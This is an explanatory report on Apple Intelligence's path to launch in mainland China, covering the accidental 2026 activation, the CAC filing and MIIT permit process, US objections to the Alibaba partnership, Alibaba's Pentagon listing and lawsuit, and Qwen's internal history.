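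Gurman rejected both ideas. He argued that Apple would not launch AI in such an important market without an announcement, or in the middle of the night there. He then wrote on X that Apple had activated the features by mistake, that they had been "ready to go for months" and that the company still lacked regulatory approval. He added that the activation was unrelated to iOS 26.5 and that no launch was imminent. MacTech's *Apple accidentally rolls out Apple Intelligence in China* (2026) reproduced the post.

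Apple withdrew the features after about three hours, according to CnTechPost's *Apple pulls AI features in China hours after surprise midnight launch*. Users who had already downloaded the models lost access to them.

Apple told China Daily that a bug had briefly let users in China reach AI models normally available only in other regions, and that it had quickly fixed the problem. Ma (2026), in *Apple fixes glitch that enabled Apple Intelligence access in China*, reported that the bug affected iPads as well as iPhones. Apple also said it was taking part in China's regulatory process for AI models and looked forward to introducing the features once it had clearance, but it gave no date. CnTechPost reported that Apple told the Chinese news outlet Cailian it was "actively pushing" for a launch.

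A failed regional block would explain how this could happen without a new version of iOS. A year earlier, heise online had reported that Apple had apparently built a strict block to keep the Western version off iPhones bought in China. The features were already in the operating system, and the phone downloads the models separately, so if the block stopped working, a Chinese iPhone could download the foreign models. Apple has not described the bug in that much detail. An Apple customer service representative called the appearance of AI functions after an update a "normal technical situation", according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Intelligence Accidentally Goes Live In China Without Regulatory Approval* (2026).

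You Yunting, a Shanghai intellectual property lawyer, warned that the authorities could treat even a brief release as an unapproved service and penalise Apple, according to eWeek's *Apple Intelligence Just Leaked in China (It Wasn’t Supposed to)* (2026). There is no public record of a penalty, and the CAC registered Apple Intelligence less than four months later.

### Was the product finished?

Apple Intelligence's brief appearance in mainland China suggested that its features might be technically ready for that market, according to TechNode's *Apple Intelligence briefly appears in Chinese mainland before withdrawal* (2026). That conclusion depends on which version users saw.

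Most of the evidence suggests that users got the foreign version. Apple said the bug gave access to models from other regions. Gurman noticed that the software used Google's image search, which China blocks. Users also reported seeing Image Playground, which the first Chinese release lacks.

Some evidence counts against Apple's explanation. Posts described the software as a test version labelled for the Chinese mainland. City News Service reported that users shared screenshots in which the system named Baidu's Ernie when asked what it was. L0vetodream also thought it was running a Baidu model. But screenshots are easy to fake, and chatbots often misidentify themselves, partly because they learn from text in which other chatbots describe themselves. Apple may also have connected some Chinese services but not yet others. Even so, Apple's explanation fits more of what people saw.

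The accident doesn't support the claim that Apple had a finished Chinese product. Users may have had the foreign version, in which case the accident isn't evidence of whether the Chinese one was ready. If they had the Chinese version, it was unfinished, because part of Visual Intelligence relied on a service that people in China could not normally reach.

Google's search is a small part of the product, though. Apple could replace it with a Chinese service, as it later did, without changing the models that rewrite text or clean up photos. The product could therefore have been nearly finished even if it still needed this replacement.

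Gurman may also have had better evidence than the accident. He has long had sources on Apple's plans, and they could have told him that the Chinese version was ready, even though the phones that night were running another one. "Ready" may have meant only that Apple had a version it was willing to release once the CAC agreed. Later reports of a model trained for China and a local "security mechanism" suggest that Apple kept working on the product afterwards.

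His report is weak evidence about May 2025 in any case, because "for months" in March 2026 could easily mean since the previous autumn or winter. The evidence from early 2025 is thinner. The companies had something to submit to the CAC, and iOS 18.4 contained traces of a Chinese version. Companies can apply for approval before they finish a product, so Apple might have missed May even if the CAC had approved the applications promptly. But the people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed the stalled approval, and there is no mention of unfinished software in the accounts of their remarks.

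## Which Chinese approvals were needed, and why did they take until October 2026?

Apple needed two clearances before it could switch on Apple Intelligence in China. The CAC had to accept a filing for the AI, and the MIIT had to update the network access permit of each iPhone that would run it. The CAC completed the filing on 8 July 2026. The MIIT renewed the permits on 29 September, and the public learned of the renewals on 14 October. Alibaba's models already had their own filings, so the long wait was for Apple's part of the product.

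### How a filing works

Despite its name, "filing" works as a licence. Providers must file if their services can shape public opinion or mobilise society, as 林 (2024) explained on TMTPost. That covers almost any public tool that writes text or makes pictures. The CAC announced the first successful applicants, including Baidu's Ernie Bot, on 31 August 2023.

An application goes through four stages:

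1. The company assesses the model itself or hires an outside assessor.
2. It applies to the CAC's office in its province. The application includes the security assessment, the terms of service, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. The provincial office checks the documents and tries out the model.
4. The CAC in Beijing reviews the case with other ministries and issues a filing number.

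Each number starts with the name of a province or city. Apple's starts with Shanghai, where its Chinese subsidiary applied, and Qwen's starts with Zhejiang, Alibaba's home province.

A lighter procedure, called registration, applies to companies that build an app on a model someone else has already filed. By 30 June 2026, 988 services had been filed with the CAC and another 598 apps or features had been registered, according to NetEase's *国家网信办发布端侧生成式人工智能服务备案公告* (2026).

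In 2024, a CAC official promised foreign phone makers a simple process if they used approved Chinese models, according to MacTech's *Apple has officially partnered with Alibaba to bring Apple Intelligence features* (2025). The official may have meant registration, but Apple kept its own models, so it needed a full filing.

### How assessors test a model

For the current test, assessors work from GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services, though it is formally only recommended. In force since 1 November 2025, it lists 31 risks, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and incitement to subversion, and sets three checks on a model's answers.

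| Check | Size of the question bank | Questions drawn for the test | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | No more than 5% refused |

With the smallest permitted samples, a model can give 100 unacceptable answers in the first check and still pass. It can make up to 15 mistakes in each of the other two. The third check stops companies from passing by making their models refuse too many questions. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model that refused to discuss China at all would pass the second check but fail the third.

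The standard also covers training data. Reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The list of blocked keywords must have at least 10,000 entries.

A technical document from February 2024 had already set much the same thresholds. The new standard took effect while Apple was waiting, but it is unlikely to have delayed the company much.

### What is known about models on a phone

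This test suits a chatbot that answers questions, but Apple's on-device models mostly rewrite, summarise or translate text that the user supplies. If a user asks Writing Tools to proofread an essay on a banned subject, the model only corrects the grammar of existing text. A bank of questions doesn't obviously settle whether the model should refuse.

Controlling a model after launch is also harder on a phone, because the phone has to download every change to the filter. The self-updating "security mechanism" in iOS 27 would handle those downloads.

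The CAC has published little about how it handles such models. Its July 2026 notice, which the state broadcaster reproduced in *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (张, 2026), cited the 2023 Interim Measures as its basis and mentioned no separate rules for phones. Products with generative AI must show their filing details on screen, according to 手机之家's *网信部门公示7款手机端侧生成式人工智能备案，三星盖乐世AI上榜* (2026). *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* reported that Apple must also get the Chinese government's approval for later updates to the models.

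The CAC has not said whether it tested Apple's models with a filter switched on. With a keyword filter, a model that refuses too little on its own could still score above the 95% line. Apple would then have had less reason to retrain the model for China.

### The July 2026 filing

The CAC announced the filing on 15 July, a week after completing it. The same notice covered services from Samsung, Huawei, Oppo, Vivo, Xiaomi and ZTE, according to MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026), though Caixin named Nubia, ZTE's phone brand, instead of ZTE. 李 (2026) noted in *7款手机端侧大模型通过备案，苹果智能在列* that, unlike in its earlier announcements, the CAC described these models as running on the device and tied each of them to a single brand of phone.

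Apple's filing belongs to Apple Technology Development (Shanghai) and covers a model called "Apple智能", the Chinese name of Apple Intelligence, for use on Apple phones, according to 凤凰网's *国行iPhone 15 Pro及以上机型新增Apple智能和通义千问备案，支持机型与Apple智能吻合* (2026). Apple is therefore the registered provider, as the wording of the Measures suggested it must be.

Alibaba's plans went beyond phones. The July statement that Daring Fireball quoted also covered iPads, Macs and the Vision Pro. Apple's filing did not include those devices, which is probably why the December release is for iPhones only.

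Baidu had confirmed only that it was working with Apple, but an unnamed source told Reuters that the features would use models from both Alibaba and Baidu, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China*.

The CAC had cleared Apple's service. Alibaba's Qwen model had already been open to the public in China for almost three years, but some headlines, such as The Next Web's *Alibaba stock jumps 4% after Qwen is approved to run Apple Intelligence*, presented the decision as an approval for Qwen.

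### Alibaba's separate approvals

The iPhone permits that came to light in October list three filing numbers, one for Apple Intelligence and two for Alibaba's models. Each number appears to contain a date, and these dates suggest that the filings were not all new, although China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) described all three as newly filed.

| Service | Filing number | Apparent date |
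|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Tongyi Qianwen) | ZheJiang-TongYiQianWen-20230901 | 1 September 2023 |
| Tongyi Wanxiang, Alibaba's image and video model | Shanghai-TongYiWanXiang-202410090024 | 9 October 2024 |
| Apple Intelligence | Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057 | 16 June 2025 |

Only the appearance of Alibaba's approval numbers on Apple's phone permits was new. Qwen's approval almost certainly dates from September 2023, since Alibaba opened the model to the public that month. The date of Tongyi Wanxiang's approval is less certain because the only evidence for it is the approval number.

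Apple's filing number indicates June 2025, but the CAC completed the filing on 8 July 2026, so dates inferred from these numbers need care. The earlier date may be when the authorities accepted the application, but they have not explained it.

If that reading is right, Apple's application entered the formal process only after the May 2025 target had passed, and twelve days after the Financial Times reported that the companies' applications had stalled. The review that ended in July 2026 would then have lasted almost thirteen months, instead of the seventeen implied by The Information's report of a submission four months earlier. Officials could have spent those four months on preliminary checks, or Apple could have replaced its first application with a new one.

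### The iPhone permits

The second clearance became public on 14 October, when users searching the MIIT's records found that Apple had renewed the permits of several iPhones and added the three filing numbers, according to WikiTree's *아이폰 접속 허가에 알리바바 큐원 올랐다* (2026), a Korean account of reports by BigGo Finance and the South China Morning Post. The iPhone Duo had received a trial permit on 2 September, and Apple renewed it with the AI models added on 29 September.

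Every iPhone from the 15 Pro onwards got the same addition that day. 凤凰网 noted that the iPhone 15 and 15 Plus, which cannot run Apple Intelligence, did not. This pattern is good evidence that the renewals were about the AI features and had little to do with routine approval of a new phone.

Tongyi Wanxiang, which is on the list, turns text into pictures and video, so it is probably the model behind the images that "Qwen" makes in Writing Tools. None of the three numbers is for a Baidu model. Baidu may have ended up supplying only image search, which finds existing pictures and so might not need a generative AI filing.

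On 15 October Tim Cook, by then Apple's executive chairman, said in an interview in Shanghai that Apple Intelligence had been approved for China. He promised a test version that month, China Daily reported, but it did not come until 4 November.

### Why clearance in July did not bring a launch in July

The CAC's clearance made the service legal to offer, but the phones still needed updated permits. *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* reported that Apple had received only initial clearance in July and needed more for a consumer launch. The MIIT updated the permits twelve weeks after the filing.

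The press accounts do not identify the rule that required the permit renewals. The MIIT may demand a new permit whenever a phone maker adds a filed AI model, or Apple may have updated the records at the ministry's request. The first seems more likely because Apple changed the permits of phones it had been selling for up to three years. It is also unknown when Apple asked for the renewals, so the twelve weeks may include time Apple spent preparing its request.

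Missing permits caused only part of the delay. Apple released a test version five weeks after the MIIT renewed the permits, and it planned the public release for about eleven weeks after the renewals. A finished product could have launched sooner, but Apple still had to connect Siri to Alibaba's service, set up the login and test the result. It also usually releases features of this size with a scheduled update.

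Apple also could not have switched on the Chinese features with iOS 27, even if they had been ready, because it released that update in mid-September, about two weeks before the renewals. MacRumors had guessed in July that the launch would come in the autumn, because companies usually release products within a few months of such approvals. The public release is due about five months after the filing, and the permits came roughly halfway through that period.

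Apple briefly posted a Mac guide to Qwen in August. WikiTree reported that after Apple removed it on 9 August, the page went back to an older version about ChatGPT. This suggests that Apple published the guide too early, so it doesn't show that the software was ready.

Nubia, another company in the July batch, seems to have moved much faster. On the day of the notice, the portal Sina reported in a headline that Nubia would present a phone with its newly filed model two days later. This suggests that a company need not take months to turn a filing into a product, although presenting a phone is easier than adding features to millions of phones already in use, and Nubia may have arranged its permits in advance.

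### Why the filing took so long

The best-supported explanation for the delay is that Apple sought approval for an AI service built for a phone, which the CAC had never granted. Political tension probably added to the wait, at least in 2025, but the only evidence that it did so later is timing. The normal queue explains little of the delay. Changes to Apple's product may also have contributed, but they are poorly documented.

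#### Ordinary review

The CAC had enough capacity to process filings. Its list grew from more than 300 models in June 2025, by the Financial Times' count, to 988 services a year later. The two counts may not use the same categories, but the regulator clearly approved hundreds of services while Apple waited. NetEase reported that it completed 120 filings in May and June 2026 alone.

The Next Web attributed the delay to content filtering requirements and the security evaluation. Those hundreds of services had to meet the same requirements, so the rules could explain a wait of more than a year only if Apple's product was unusually hard to evaluate or its models kept failing. An American company might well need several attempts to meet Chinese political standards, but there is no report that Apple failed a test.

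#### A new procedure for on-device AI

The July batch is the main evidence that Apple's nationality was not the only obstacle. The CAC cleared seven phone makers at once, five of them Chinese, and had not cleared an AI model made for phones before. If nationality had been the only obstacle, the CAC could have approved Huawei's or Xiaomi's service in 2025 and left Apple waiting. Officials would also have had good reason to work out a procedure first, because testing a model on a phone and updating its filter pose practical problems.

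This explanation has two problems. Nobody has published when the other six companies applied, and if they applied in the spring of 2026, their approvals were quick and Apple's was not. The CAC also cited no new rule, so it may have handled each application under its existing procedure and merely grouped the results in one notice.

The other difficulty is that Apple's competitors sold phones with AI features without such a filing. They may have relied on filed models that ran on servers, as Samsung could with Zhipu's. The CAC may also have tolerated on-device features from companies that had already launched them. A missing procedure can explain why no phone maker had this type of filing before July 2026, but it doesn't fully explain why Apple in particular had to wait before offering any AI features.

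#### Changes to Apple's product

Apple made a version of its own models for China, and iOS 27's code refers to a local company's security mechanism. Either could have forced the CAC to repeat parts of its review, especially if officials had to approve each new version of a model. Apple's number would fit a second application in June 2025, if the date is an application date.

The timing of these changes is unknown, however. Reuters reported on the Chinese model in August 2026, but Apple could have trained it long before. Mark Gurman reported that the features were ready by March 2026, which weakens this explanation, but the CAC could still have asked for changes to a product that Apple considered finished.

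#### Trade tension

This is the only explanation supported by testimony from people close to the applications, the two who spoke to the Financial Times in June 2025. One of them said that final clearance was up to the State Council. Their account covers the first four months after the reported submission, and the applications remained pending for another thirteen months.

Samsung is South Korean and was not a party to the tariff war, yet the CAC cleared its on-device service at the same time as Apple's. This makes it harder to blame the whole delay on US-China relations, and shows that the CAC did not simply favour Chinese companies in July. But Samsung already offered AI features in China through a local partner, so a late filing did it much less harm, and its case is a poor guide to how the CAC treated Apple before July.

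The trade truce of late 2025 brought no quick approval, which is some evidence that politics was not the main obstacle. But the CAC completed Apple's filing roughly two months after Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held a summit in May 2026. That timing fits the view that the State Council was holding the application back, since officials might have waited for the two leaders to meet before releasing it.

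Only the timing supports that link. Neither government has connected the summit to Apple's filing, and press accounts of the July clearance cite no one who does. Six other phone makers were cleared at the same time, and the CAC completed those 120 other filings in May and June, so diplomacy isn't needed to explain a July approval. The timing of the September permits could likewise reflect Apple's launch schedule rather than diplomacy, since they came shortly before the iPhone Duo went on sale in China.

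The other phone makers' application dates would be the best evidence of what caused the delay. If Huawei also applied in early 2025 and waited until July 2026, the new type of service was probably the main cause. Apple's treatment would look much more political if Huawei applied a few months before the notice.

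## Why did officials in Washington object to the partnership?

American officials feared that the deal would help Alibaba build better AI, spread censored chatbots and tie Apple more closely to Chinese law. These concerns became public in May 2025, and the data terms that Alibaba announced in October 2026 address only part of the first concern. In June 2026 the Pentagon also added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list, but the listing does not forbid Apple to work with Alibaba.

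### What officials asked Apple

On 17 May 2025 the New York Times reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the White House and congressional officials were examining the deal. Reuters relayed the story in *Trump administration concerned by Apple's plan to put Alibaba's AI on iPhones* but could not immediately confirm it, and neither company immediately responded to Reuters. Other outlets' accounts are based on the same Times article, so they don't corroborate it.

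White House officials and members of the House Select Committee on China questioned Apple executives directly. They asked what data Apple would share with Alibaba and whether the company was making any commitments to Chinese regulators (Ha, 2025, *U.S. lawmakers have concerns about Apple-Alibaba deal*). AppleInsider wrote that they also asked whether Chinese companies would get access to advanced AI models. The executives couldn't answer most of the questions about data and commitments, according to The American Bazaar.

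The accounts do not explain why the executives who met the officials seemed not to know details of the deal. Apple and Alibaba had reportedly submitted features to the CAC three months earlier, so someone at Apple must have known what the application contained. But the companies may still have been negotiating their data terms, or the executives may not have worked on the deal. They may also have known the details but been bound by a confidentiality agreement.

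Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, called the lack of transparency about the deal "extremely disturbing" and asked why Apple would work with a company that allegedly had ties to the Chinese government, according to MacRumors' *Apple's AI Partnership With Alibaba Draws Scrutiny From Washington*. AppleInsider reported that he also had "serious concerns" that Alibaba would collect data to refine its models, and that he thought the deal let Apple "turn a blind eye" to the rights of iPhone users in China.

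### Would the deal improve Alibaba's AI?

Krishnamoorthi was concerned about the data Alibaba could use to improve its models. A company can improve a chatbot by training it on users' questions and their responses to its answers, and iPhone users could supply a great deal of both. MacRumors reported that officials feared better Chinese models might in turn benefit China's military.

Alibaba has promised not to train its models on users' requests or Qwen's answers, which directly addresses this concern if Alibaba keeps the promise. No arrangement for outsiders to check has been reported.

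The promise may also be narrower than an earlier version. The Mac guide that Apple posted and withdrew in August 2026 barred Alibaba from using submitted material to "train or improve" its models, according to MacRumors. The October announcement, as 闫 reported it, mentions only training. Under that wording, Alibaba could study which questions Qwen answers badly and correct the weakness with other data. The difference may just be loose drafting, but officials worried about Alibaba's progress would want to know which wording is in the contract.

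Greg Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described a broader objection, that American companies shouldn't give Chinese ones an advantage while the two countries are in an AI race. Contract terms on data can't resolve that objection, because Alibaba would gain from the deal even if it never saw a user's request. Qwen gets a place in the iPhone's operating system, and Alibaba can tell other customers that Apple chose it. If Alibaba helped to train Apple's Chinese model, as Reuters reported, its engineers may also have learned from that work.

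Apple's best defence is that it needed a Chinese partner, which MacRumors stated as fact in November 2025. If Apple had offered no AI in China, customers who wanted it could have bought a Huawei or Xiaomi phone instead. Chinese AI would have gained users either way, and Apple would have lost the most. Without the deal, however, Alibaba would have missed the prestige of working with Apple, so the defence weakens Allen's argument but doesn't refute it.

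The defence also makes a fairly strong case that Apple needed Alibaba's help with approval, but its case for putting Qwen in Siri is mainly commercial. A CAC official said in 2024 that approval would be difficult for foreign companies without local partners. Chinese rules do not ban foreign models, however, and Apple's own models run most of the Chinese features. Apple could conceivably have used a local company for the "security mechanism" mentioned in iOS 27's code and launched without an outside chatbot. Users would then have had no long or open-ended answers, which would have been a real handicap against Chinese phones.

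### Would the deal spread censored chatbots?

Alibaba's data terms don't affect the second objection, which is about censorship, because a chatbot can refuse to discuss a banned subject whether or not its owner stores the user's question.

In mainland China, though, the deal takes little away from users, because every legal chatbot there has to follow the same content rules. Someone who asks Siri a political question and gets a cautious answer from Qwen would have got much the same answer from Alibaba's own app. The deal makes censored answers easier to reach, but there was no legal uncensored service for it to replace. Its effect outside China should be small, since it reaches only people who take a Chinese iPhone abroad.

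Apple's own models are a harder case because, if Alibaba's filter works as Bloomberg described, an American company's software will withhold or alter text for political reasons. A user who asks the phone to summarise a news article might unknowingly get a summary that omits the article's most sensitive paragraph.

China's content rules apply to every provider, so Apple's AI would be subject to political censorship there with or without a local partner. Apple could avoid this only by not offering AI in China. Whether that would serve Chinese users better is a matter of judgement. Krishnamoorthi was worried about their rights, but a user who mainly wants to translate phone calls might prefer a censored product to none.

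### Would the deal expose Apple to Chinese law?

The objection to Apple's commitments to Chinese regulators has held up best. As the registered provider, Apple has to report users who break the law with the service and answer inspectors' questions about its models. U.S. officials asked Apple about this kind of commitment in 2025. Apple has not said in its public announcements what it submitted for its filing or whether it promised the CAC anything more.

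Alibaba's promise about training would not stop the Chinese state from demanding any user requests the company stores, and Alibaba has not publicly ruled out storing them. 9to5Mac doubted that Apple's usual privacy protections would apply in China. That doubt is reasonable, although the site based it on the overstated claim that Chinese law permits only Chinese models.

The product's design limits data exposure, since most requests never leave the phone and Qwen is optional. Most of the data will belong to people in China, but some Americans could be affected, for instance if a user in Shanghai asked Qwen about a document written by a colleague in Chicago.

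The argument that Apple needed a local partner explains why it accepted these obligations, but doesn't answer the officials' objection. It supports their point that a company can't offer AI in China without accepting such obligations. Apple was already subject to Chinese law as a phone maker, so the deal increased a legal exposure it had accepted long before.

### Allegations of military ties

In May 2025, Defense Department and intelligence officials were already looking beyond the Apple deal to Alibaba's ties to the Communist Party and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, according to MacRumors' summary of the New York Times report. The administration had also discussed putting Alibaba and other Chinese AI companies on a list that would bar them from doing business with American companies, which would have ended the partnership. The Pentagon eventually used the much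 weaker 1260H list.

On 7 October 2025, Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg told the heads of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees in a letter that the Pentagon had concluded that Alibaba, Baidu and the electric car maker BYD should be added to the list of companies that aid China's military. Bloomberg made the letter public seven weeks later in *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025).

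On 15 November, the Financial Times described a White House memo containing the more serious allegation that Alibaba provided technical support for Chinese military "operations" against American targets. The newspaper said it could not independently verify this, according to AFP's *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (2025).

The memo also alleged that Alibaba gave the Chinese government and the PLA access to customers' IP addresses, Wi-Fi information and payment records, as well as "different AI-related services". *White House memo accuses Alibaba of supporting the PLA* (2025), by Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, called it notable, "true or not", that the White House had named AI services as a means of gathering military intelligence. AFP's account of the memo does not mention Apple, but an official who believed the allegation would have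 had an obvious reason to worry about Qwen on iPhones.

Alibaba told AFP that the claims were "completely false". It called the memo a "malicious PR operation" by "a rogue voice" who wanted to undermine President Trump's trade deal with China, which was then about two weeks old. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the accusation "extremely irresponsible". He said China would never require companies to break local laws by collecting or handing over data located in foreign countries.

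Liu's assurance covers data held abroad, so it would not apply to the requests that iPhone users in China send to Qwen, assuming Alibaba processes them in China.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, treated the allegations as confirmation of what he had long argued. In May he had called for American stock exchanges to delist Alibaba. In a statement published by the committee (*Moolenaar*, 2025), he said that "a Chinese company anywhere in the world is subject to Chinese law" and that Alibaba therefore had no choice but to hand over sensitive data. He cited Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, as an example of what happens to those who resist. His argument about what Beijing could force Alibaba to do does not show that Alibaba helped the PLA, and the press accounts of the memo give no evidence that would let an outsider judge whether it did.

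### The 1260H listing

On 13 February 2026, the Pentagon posted an updated 1260H list that named Alibaba, then withdrew it within minutes. The final version, published on 8 June, added 65 entities, 17 of them parent companies and the rest subsidiaries of companies already on the list, according to the law firm WilmerHale's client note *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026).

The final listing came eight months after Feinberg's letter, although the Pentagon had already reached its conclusion by the time of the letter. The United States and China agreed to a trade truce about three weeks after the letter, and Trump met Xi in May 2026, less than four weeks before the listing. The administration may have delayed the listing to protect those talks, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

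The Pentagon's stated reason was more technical than the allegations in the White House memo. It determined that Alibaba was affiliated with the MIIT and "indirectly affiliated with" the agency that supervises China's state-owned companies. It therefore called Alibaba a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the court case that followed, *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. The Pentagon could make this finding without showing that Alibaba gave customer data to the PLA or took part in operations against the United States.

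A lot therefore depends on what counts as affiliation. Being regulated by the MIIT is presumably not enough, because Apple would then count as affiliated too. The ministry licenses iPhones for Chinese networks, and no technology company of any size can operate in China without dealing with it.

Alibaba replied that the Pentagon's determinations "have no basis in fact or law". According to Daily Sabah's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation*, the company said its board was independent, no director had any military affiliation, and it built its products for retail, logistics and business computing. The last point is weak evidence, since an army can use ordinary cloud computing as easily as a retailer can.

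Apple would have had trouble finding a large Chinese partner that Washington trusted. The Pentagon listed Baidu on the same day as Alibaba, and it had listed Tencent in 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. Apple had reportedly also considered DeepSeek and Moonshot. In April 2026, Moolenaar's committee and the House Committee on Homeland Security named both, along with Alibaba, when they opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026).

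### What the listing does, and whether it restricts Apple

The listing imposes no formal sanctions, according to Baptista and Chen's (2026) Reuters report, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. It mainly restricts what the Pentagon buys. Since June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from contracting with listed companies, and from June 2027 it also may not buy their products or services through other companies. Neither rule prevents private American companies from doing business with Alibaba, and Apple confirmed the partnership almost five months after the listing.

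Apple is not on the list, so the ban on direct contracts does not apply to it. Working with Alibaba in China does not by itself disqualify Apple from selling to the Pentagon, and the purchasing rules do not cover other government departments.

The 2027 rule could affect which iPhones the Pentagon can buy. An iPhone that it buys and uses in the United States offers ChatGPT, not Qwen, so it should contain no Alibaba service. The Pentagon might have to avoid buying iPhones in mainland China, because phones sold there keep the Chinese version even when used abroad. If Apple puts the software that connects to Qwen in every copy of iOS and switches it off outside China, a strict official could also ask whether every iPhone includes an Alibaba product. That reading seems strained, because the Pentagon would be buying Apple's code, not Alibaba's model, but it is unclear how the Pentagon will apply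 the rule to such cases.

Until a court intervened, a related law on lobbying posed a more immediate risk to the Pentagon's American suppliers than using Alibaba's AI did. The law bars the Pentagon from doing business with companies whose lobbyists also work for a listed Chinese company. Fortune (2026) reported in July that lobbying firms had to choose between Pentagon suppliers and listed Chinese companies, and gave up the Chinese clients. A source told Baptista and Chen that Alibaba fired dozens of its Washington lobbyists after the June listing.

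The label can also put companies off without any legal force. Alibaba said it had already lost business partners because of the label, according to *Alibaba sues the Pentagon* (Cabili, 2026). Chelsey Tam, an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, thought it could deter American investors and corporate partners until the courts or the Pentagon resolved the matter. It did not deter Apple, which had far more at stake in China than most companies.

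### Alibaba's challenge in court

Alibaba sued the Defense Department in federal court in California on 23 June 2026, fifteen days after the listing. It argued that the Pentagon had broken the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make decisions, by acting in an "arbitrary and capricious" way. It also argued that the designation was unconstitutionally vague, that the Pentagon had denied it due process, and that the lobbying ban was unconstitutional.

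Alibaba has so far won only on lobbying. On 5 July Judge Eumi K. Lee approved an agreement between the two sides that suspended the lobbying ban for Alibaba while she considered its request for a longer order. The suspension would end when she ruled or 60 days after the hearing, whichever came first. She heard arguments on 27 August and granted a preliminary injunction on 26 October, the sixtieth day.

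The injunction stops the government from denying Pentagon contracts to companies for using lobbying firms that also represent Alibaba. Alibaba stays on the list, and the court will decide separately whether to remove it, according to Morningstar's *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026). Tam called the ruling "a symbolic and procedural win" and expected little effect on Alibaba's finances because its American business is negligible.

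Two other Chinese companies had more success against their listings in August, Baptista and Chen reported. A federal court temporarily blocked the listing of WuXi AppTec, a biotechnology company. An appeals court told a lower court to reconsider the case of the drone maker DJI, after finding merit in its argument that the unclassified records did not support the Pentagon's conclusion. Alibaba has some reason for hope because judges were willing to question the Pentagon's judgement in these cases, but the Pentagon may have better evidence against Alibaba than it had against the other two companies.

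### Washington's response to the launch

No American official appears to have responded publicly to the CAC's clearance of Apple Intelligence in July 2026, or to the partnership announcement and the test version that autumn. None of the press releases that the House Select Committee on China (2026) issued between 10 August and 17 September addressed the deal, although Apple had briefly published its guide to Qwen just before then. Officials may have contacted Apple privately, since their questions in 2025 were also private until the New York Times reported them.

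The lack of a public response is odd, because Congress was pursuing other companies over much smaller dealings with Alibaba. In the summer of 2026 Moolenaar wrote to Monumental Sports & Entertainment, which owns Washington's professional basketball and ice hockey teams. He asked it to confirm that it had ended or would end its business with Alibaba and to hand over their agreements by 15 July.

Apple's case differs from those of Airbnb and Anysphere, the two companies that House investigators singled out in April. The committee chairmen complained that those companies' use of Chinese models threatened "critical infrastructure Americans use every day", whereas Apple uses Qwen only in the Chinese version of its AI. The White House may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel. In May 2026 it planned to invite Tim Cook on Trump's trip to China, according to a Semafor report cited by MacRumors. Neither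 explanation accounts for the letter to Monumental, and it is not known whether Apple gave Congress the answers its executives lacked in 2025.

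## What trouble did Alibaba's Qwen team have?

The Qwen team first had to persuade other parts of Alibaba to use its models, and then catch up with DeepSeek. In early 2026 three senior members left, two of them during a dispute over reorganisation, hiring and computing power. Alibaba then rearranged its AI business several times before naming a new head of Qwen in September. None of this seems to have delayed Apple Intelligence in China, which had missed its first reported launch date ten months before the March resignations.

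*Apple's China AI partner has had a rough ride* (Lucia, 2026), published on TechNode two days after the Chinese test version came out, tells much of this history. The rough ride in the title is Qwen's. The editor's note presents the Apple partnership as the high point of "an unusually fast ascent" that internal scepticism, competition and senior departures made difficult.

### Doubts inside Alibaba

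Qwen started as a side project, according to *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?*, an article in the newsletter Recode China AI. When Alibaba announced its first models in 2023, it said it would soon build them into its businesses. But its six business units chose their own technology, and some teams found Qwen unimpressive. They kept using other companies' models, such as Meta's open-weight Llama, well into 2024, employees told The Information for an article on Alibaba's rise in open-source AI.

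Publishing the models helped Qwen improve. Outside developers adapted them and reported what worked, and the team credited this feedback with helping Qwen2.5 get better at languages, coding and mathematics. Lucia wrote that by late 2024 Qwen2.5 was winning over developers in China and the United States, as well as more teams inside Alibaba. Alibaba also had a commercial reason to give models away, because some organisations that adopted them later bought services from Alibaba Cloud.

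The timing may help explain why Apple tried Baidu first. When Apple's approach to Baidu became public in the spring of 2024, some Alibaba staff still preferred an American model to Qwen. By the end of that year, Qwen was much stronger and Apple's work with Baidu had run into trouble. But neither Apple nor Alibaba has given this as a reason.

### DeepSeek and Qwen3

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. The release put pressure on DeepSeek's Chinese competitors to offer better reasoning at a lower price. Apple reportedly passed over DeepSeek, but some Alibaba businesses tried R1, including the travel site Fliggy and the wholesale marketplace Alibaba.com.

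The Information also wrote that Alibaba's business units had "switched over completely to Qwen", a passage Parekh quoted in *AI: China leads US in open source LLM AIs*. The same article mentions the experiments with R1, so either those were brief or "completely" was too strong.

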